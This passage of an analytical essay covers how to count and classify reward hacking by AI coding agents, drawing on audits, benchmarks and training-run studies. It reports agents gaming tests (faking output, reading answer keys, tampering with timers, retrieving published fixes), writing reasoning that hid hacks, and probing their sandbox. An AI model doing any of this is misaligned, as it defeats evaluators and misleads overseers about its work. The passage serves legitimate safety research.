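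The formula also assumes that the two methods work independently, but most methods catch the same obvious hacks. Suppose a set of runs contains 40 obvious hacks and 60 subtle ones, and each method catches 90 percent of the obvious ones and 10 percent of the subtle ones. Each method then finds 42 hacks, about 33 of which the other also finds. The formula gives an estimated total of 42 × 42 / 33, or about 53, instead of 100. The two methods together found 51 different hacks, so the estimate implies that they missed about two instead of 49.

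METR's methods probably have such a shared blind spot, since both would miss a hack that failed and looked like ordinary code. METR concluded that the disagreements between the methods could mean it had significantly underestimated the amount of hacking. The formula can also overestimate the total if one method catches mainly successful hacks and the other mainly failed ones, because the two will then rarely catch the same hack.

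High agreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Gabor and colleagues measured hacking in EvilGenie with a language model judge, hidden tests and a check for edited test files. Adding the hidden tests to the judge improved detection very little. That could mean the judge had already found nearly everything, or that both methods missed the same hacks. The study's comparison of the methods with human review supports the first explanation, at least for unambiguous cases.

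Another approach is to run a detector on transcripts known to contain hacks and measure the share it catches. In *Terminal Wrench*, GPT-5.4 judged transcripts of exploits and of legitimate solutions. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of the legitimate ones, it caught 82 percent of the hacks when the transcripts included the agent's commentary and 44 percent when they contained only the actions and their results. At those rates, 44 detected hacks imply a true total of about 54 with the commentary and 100 without it.

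This correction works only if the unknown hacks resemble the known ones. METR warns that MALT contains few natural examples of concerning behaviour and that they lack diversity, so a monitor that does well on MALT may still do badly elsewhere. Planted weaknesses give more certain labels, but the hacking rate for one kind of weakness is a poor substitute for the rate for another. Across the 12 models tested in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the average rate was 34.8 percent when the weakness was a bug and 3.8 percent when it was a chance to edit an opponent's instructions.

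### Categories that have not turned up yet

The Good–Turing rule estimates the chance that the next case will belong to a new category. Suppose a coder has sorted 60 cases, and 9 of them are the only case in their category. The rule predicts that about 15 percent (9/60) of further cases from the same sources will need a new category. This is because if one of the 60 cases were removed at random and treated as a new arrival, there would be a 9 in 60 chance that none of the other 59 shared its category.

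The estimate depends on how finely the coder divides the cases. Five broad categories would probably each contain several of the 60 cases, so the rule would predict almost no new categories. A scheme with 54 kinds of exploit would have many categories with only one case, which would raise the estimate. Unmerged duplicates lower the estimate, because they can make a category with one case appear to have several.

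The restriction to "the same sources" matters most, as an experiment on benchmark tasks shows. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A task counted as hackable if a patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the known correct fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the whole set three times and found 28, 29 and 28 hackable tasks. These 85 finds covered 35 different tasks, 6 of which were found in only one attempt. If tasks are treated like categories, the rule predicts that about 7 percent of Sonnet 5.5's further finds would be tasks it had not already found.

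The search may have been nearly complete for Sonnet 5.5, but not necessarily for a stronger model. With the same prompt, the older Claude Sonnet 4 had found only 11 hackable tasks. Repeating Sonnet 4's search would have measured what Sonnet 4 tends to find, not what a stronger attacker could find.

Published cases have the same problem, because the rule describes the next case to reach the coder, not the next hack to happen. A category whose hacks never reach the coder's sources adds to neither the 9 nor the 60, so the estimate would be 15 percent whether there were no such categories or a hundred. The rule also stops applying when the sources change, for instance when a developer first describes its training hacks.

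### Systematic searches of tasks and runs

The only remedy for those limits is data collected by searching every task or run in a set, including the unremarkable ones. *Terminal Wrench* started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and ran more than 40,000 trials in which agents were told to look for ways to pass the verifier without solving the task as intended. It found at least one apparent hack in 395 tasks. After more trials, human spot checks and automatic classification, it confirmed 331 tasks as hackable, about 18 percent of the original set.

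The 3,632 exploit transcripts have these labels, and one transcript can have several:

| Label | What the agent did | Transcripts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| hollow-implementation | passed the tests with no real logic | 2,243 | 62% |
| output-spoofing | made up the expected output | 1,071 | 29% |
| constraint-loophole | met the letter of the task only | 849 | 23% |
| structural-extraction | read the verifier or answer key | 529 | 15% |
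| binary-hijacking | replaced system tools or libraries | 428 | 12% |
| algorithmic-simplification | used a trivial method that happened to pass | 339 | 9% |
| mutable-input-tampering | changed shared data | 322 | 9% |
| keyword-gaming | added dead code to satisfy a text check | 312 | 9% |
| metric-spoofing | manipulated timers, counters or scores | 236 | 6% |
| security-downgrading | weakened security while claiming compliance | 80 | 2% |
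| deceptive-rationalization | presented the exploit as legitimate | 38 | 1% |

In most of the exploits here, the agent wrote something with no real content and the tests accepted it, which points to a weak scoring rule rather than to scoring code that the agent could alter. The best-known hacks by o3, such as the kernel that interfered with its timer and the stub that replaced METR's scoring code, involve less common kinds of tampering.

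These counts cover only elicited hacks and depend on which benchmarks and models were chosen. One benchmark, SETA, supplied 241 of the 331 tasks and two thirds of the exploits. Tasks averaged 11 exploits each, so a few highly exploitable tasks can inflate a category's count. The models also responded differently to the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 1,119 hacks and 1,027 legitimate solutions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 1,495 hacks and only 38 legitimate solutions.

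In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, searched for hacks that no prompt had requested. Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes. The auditor saw the problem and the full transcript, but not whether the run had passed. It judged that Opus had found the published fix on the web in 57 percent of runs and in the project's version history in 9 percent. Of the successful runs, 63 percent had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

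Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If 63 percent of its original successes were retrieved fixes, they accounted for about 55 percentage points of its score. It lost only 14 points in the second run, so it could apparently have solved most of those tasks without retrieving the fixes. The audit therefore measures how often Opus retrieved a fix, and the drop in score is a closer measure of how often it needed one.

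Both figures have limits. Cursor used a model as the auditor. It also sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, though it reported that Composer's score fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. Cursor's copies of the tasks also predated a change that removed future history from SWE-bench's environments. Jain adds that hacking became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping.

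The frequency of retrieval is still informative for a taxonomy, because Cursor's auditor found the behaviour in most runs, yet it has no close counterpart among the language-model entries in Krakovna's list. CAISI had found successful retrieval in only 0.1 percent of its SWE-bench Verified logs, but with different models and tasks. Neither rate can be assumed to hold in other set-ups.

Zhang's study for Transluce examined real coding sessions instead of benchmarks, but its rates also depend on a model's judgement. Almost half of the severe cases of evading monitoring came from one user's sessions, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules. Omissions were harder for the judge to detect than actions, because detecting an omission requires reading the whole transcript. A record of ordinary coding work therefore probably understates silent omissions.

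### Evidence from training runs

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of flaws in training environments. It comes from General Reasoning, a developer that trained teams of up to nine copies of one model to work together, and describes audits of 147 environments every one to three days during training. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. Software searched for suspicious commands, text that resembled a hidden answer and large clusters of sessions with identical scores. The researchers also rebuilt and examined the work from the three best sessions in each environment.

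They counted the environments in which they had made at least one repair of each kind. An environment can appear in more than one row:

| Reward-hacking flaw | Environments repaired | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer leaked to the model | 60 | feedback listed the hidden tests by name |
| Constant answer earns a high score | 16 | printing "error" for every program earned most of the best honest score |
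| Work handed to existing software | 15 | a server supposedly written in Rust ran a Python server |
| Solution recoverable | 14 | later fixes remained in the version history |
| Badly designed reward | 11 | reward rose with the number of tool calls |
| Table of known outputs | 2 | a compiler looked up precomputed results |

The most common flaw was that the environment revealed the answer in feedback, error messages or the data attached to a tool's result, so the model did not need to search for it. The counts are of repaired environments, not hacks, so they include leaks that the model ignored. But when a model uses an answer that appeared in its own feedback, the transcript may contain nothing that looks like cheating.

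A constant answer is just as easy to overlook in a single transcript. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed "error" every time earned 75 percent of the best honest attempt's score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended on that score. Some of these programs may have been unfinished. The cluster shows that the scoring rule is faulty either way, because a deliberate hack and an empty program get the same score.

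Repairs also change which flaws turn up next. After Zarov and colleagues removed later fixes from the version history in one group of coding tasks, 24 of 66 sessions fetched the project or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average and the others 0.05. Adams, Patankar and Martin report a similar sequence at Poolside, another AI developer, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. One training run's score on SWE-bench Pro had jumped by 20 percent over a weekend because the model was reading the fixes in the version history. With the history gone, agents used GitHub, and then web archives and package registries. A dataset collected before the first repair would therefore have shown mostly agents reading the version history, while a later one would have shown mostly agents using outside sources.

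Rajan looked for a less obvious flaw in data from SWE-smith that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith is a public collection of coding runs, and its compilers kept only those that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of the submitted patches and compared their behaviour with that of the known correct fixes. In 19.4 percent of cases, the patch and the correct fix gave different answers on an input described in the task. Some differences were harmless, such as a change in the order of results. A model reviewer judged 6.9 percent of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests, and a second review put the plausible range at 6.4 to 10.5 percent.

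A few of these patches are recognisable hacks, such as one that identified the test's random numbers and returned answers from a table. Others are closer to bad work, such as one that loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have and another that dropped security checks from a login service. A taxonomy of flaws can include all of them, because they passed the tests despite behaving wrongly, whatever the model intended. No person labelled the cases. The sample also contains only runs that passed, so the rate is not comparable with rates for all runs.

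*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives a figure for all training runs of two models. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout the final reinforcement learning run. The grader gave confirmed hacks zero reward, which favours hacks it cannot detect, so the low confirmed rate is weak evidence about undetected ones.

### Experiments that outsiders can rerun

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AISI, repeats MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic with openly available models and three of the same hacks. The models learned about the hacks either from a prompt that asked them not to use any or from about 70,000 artificial documents. The researchers have released code, some checkpoints (saved versions of the models) and records of training attempts.

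Outsiders can use data of this kind to calculate the number of hacks per attempt at each stage of training, which they can't do with published anecdotes. But an experiment that plants three known hacks is unlikely to reveal a new category. It is more useful for showing how a search can miss hacks. When Golechha and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, some models learned to hack while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. A keyword search of the reasoning would miss those hacks, but a check of the submitted program would catch them.

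*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems planted with 26 kinds of exploit. Each problem has a weak verifier and a secure one, and a submission that passes only the weak one counts as a possible hack. Training Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters produced hacks very slowly unless the prompt asked for them. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak verifier didn't catch.

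The results also varied between model families. After training on examples of 13 kinds of exploit, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent of 13 new kinds when asked to look for them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS exploited about 25 percent and Qwen less than 5 percent. A log from one model family could therefore lack hacks that another family, trained in the same environments, would produce often.

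Microsoft's work on a small coding model shows how much a detector's definitions affect the count of hacks. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model and searched its runs for 17 behaviours, each with a numbered code. The runs were SWE-bench Verified evaluations, not training episodes. Eleven of the codes can support a verdict of hacking. The other six select runs for review or record related problems, such as a claim that tests passed when the agent never ran them.

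Software rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs, and model judges confirmed hacking in 31. Many false alarms came from agents reading the project's history. Looking up an old commit (a saved change) to learn when a bug appeared is normal debugging, but reading the later commit that fixes the bug reveals the answer. A crude search for history commands would have failed to distinguish these cases. Because the judges reviewed only flagged runs, the overlap between the two stages can't be used to estimate how many hacks the rules missed.

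The published figures also need careful reading. Kim and colleagues give the share of runs with confirmed attempts as 2.5 percent in one place and 3.07 percent in another, but 31 of 2,499 is 1.2 percent. They also report that no hack succeeded, largely because the grading software overwrites any tests the agent edited. Yet their worked example is a run they call a confirmed effective hack, in which the submitted patch closely matched the hidden fix.

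### What each kind of evidence leaves out

Rogero's list of six prominent cases or findings from 2026 is a convenient sample of anecdotes for comparison. It includes the attack on Hugging Face and a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to decode the answers. In all six, models looked for hidden answers or information about the scoring. None involves a leak in ordinary feedback or a constant answer that earned a good score, the two flaws that Zarov and colleagues repaired in the most environments.

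The difference makes sense, since a search for answers makes a better story than a program that prints "error". Several of Kim and colleagues' detector codes describe similarly dull behaviour. One covers a patch that suppresses an error message instead of fixing its cause, and another covers a special case that lets the reported example avoid the bug. A taxonomy built from anecdotes may have a category for these cases, "scoring rule", but will probably understate its size.

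Systematic data have gaps in the other direction, and can miss agents that manipulate a judging model. In *Terminal Wrench*, SWE-bench Pro and the AISI and EleutherAI experiments, coding tests score the work. There is no judging model to manipulate, so the lack of such cases reflects the choice of tasks. Zarov and colleagues repaired faults in language model graders in 11 environments, but the symptoms they list are missing verdicts, timeouts and oversized inputs. None of the text patterns they report searching for would find a message addressed to the judge. The Gaia2 case and Anthropic's accounts are better evidence of judge manipulation, although they can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

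These datasets also lack break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but they include milder attempts. In 25 environments, Zarov and colleagues saw agents probe the platform that ran their tasks, for example by trying to stop the program that executed their commands or by moving system files. The listed attempts ended only the agent's own session. Few people would publish such attempts as incidents, but they suggest that unsuccessful probing is much more common than the break-ins that make news.

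### Testing a taxonomy on held-out data

A coder can measure such gaps by testing a finished taxonomy on cases that played no part in building it. A random tenth of the original cases is not enough, because it shares all the selection effects of the rest. The test cases should come from a different source, and the procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the categories and the written sorting rules, and date them.
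2. Choose a source that contributed no cases, and check for repackaged copies of cases already coded.
3. Sample environments first and then one episode from each, so that a leaky environment doesn't dominate.
4. Have two people code each case without seeing its original label. They should record "no category fits" separately from "flaw unknown".
5. Calculate the share of cases covered, the share left unclassified, and the change in category proportions.

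In an invented example, a coder builds a taxonomy from 60 published cases and tests it on 50 from an audit. For simplicity, each case has one flaw.

| Category | Published cases | Held-out cases | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | 12 (20%) | 20 (40%) | 20 |
| Exposed answer | 15 (25%) | 15 (30%) | 5 |
| Outside access | 9 (15%) | 3 (6%) | 9 |
| Alterable scoring | 15 (25%) | 4 (8%) | 17 |
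| Swayable judge | 3 (5%) | 1 (2%) | 3 |
| No category fits | 0 (0%) | 3 (6%) | 6 |
| Flaw unknown | 6 (10%) | 4 (8%) | 2 |

The taxonomy covers 43 of the 50 held-out cases, or 86 percent. Three of the remaining seven fit no category, so the taxonomy needs to be changed to cover them. The other four can't be classified without better evidence, because the flaw involved is unknown.

To measure the change in proportions, the coder adds up the absolute differences between category shares and halves the total, because every point one category gains is a point another loses. Here the result is 31 points, so nearly a third of the held-out cases would have to change category for the proportions to match. Some of that difference is chance, since two samples of this size from one source would differ by about 17 points on average. To check whether chance could explain all of it, the coder can pool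 all 110 cases, repeatedly split them at random into groups of 60 and 50, and count how often the difference reaches 31 points. A real difference would mean that the published proportions are a poor guide to the audited environments, though the audit's proportions may not hold elsewhere either.

Vague categories can easily achieve high coverage, so their ability to predict repairs is also worth testing. Zarov and colleagues list a typical repair for each kind of flaw. A coder could predict each repair from the flaw's category alone, without seeing the list, and count the matches. The five repair-based categories cover all six of Zarov and colleagues' reward-hacking flaws, but some of the predicted repairs would be too general. For example, "Change what earns points" applies to both the table of known outputs and the constant answer, but the table needs fresh test programs for each attempt,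 and the constant answer needs a score that gives no credit for guessing.

Even a specific repair can fail. The compiler environment already tested each submission on altered copies of its programs to defeat lookup tables, but the alterations only renamed variables and changed the spacing. One agent built a table that ignored both, matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The builder had identified the right category but made the repair too narrow, so a test of repairs should include running the original exploit and close variants in the repaired environment.

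The public datasets suit different parts of such a test:

| Data | Best use in a test | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| MALT | natural hacks by many models | few hacks, found through high scores and keywords |
| *Terminal Wrench* | weak tests and alterable scoring | a prompt elicited every hack |
| Zarov and colleagues' counts | flaws in training environments | one developer's audit, in summary form |
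| Rajan's training sample | tests that accept wrong work | passing runs only, judged by models |
| AISI's training records | rates at each stage of training | three planted hacks |
| EleutherAI's problems | telling hacks from honest errors | planted exploits, mostly small models |
| Kim and colleagues' codes | borderline cases in sorting rules | one small model, judged by models |

All seven consist largely or entirely of technical tasks, so good results on them would provide little evidence about flattery, persuasive writing or other hacks that don't involve code. A coder who built a taxonomy from RH-Detect would also need to exclude from the test any rows that RH-Detect shares with MALT and *Terminal Wrench*.

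If the test leads the coder to add a category, the held-out cases have helped shape the taxonomy. Retesting the revised version on them would make it look better than it is, so the coder needs an untouched source for the next round. Because few suitable datasets are available, it makes sense to use them one at a time.
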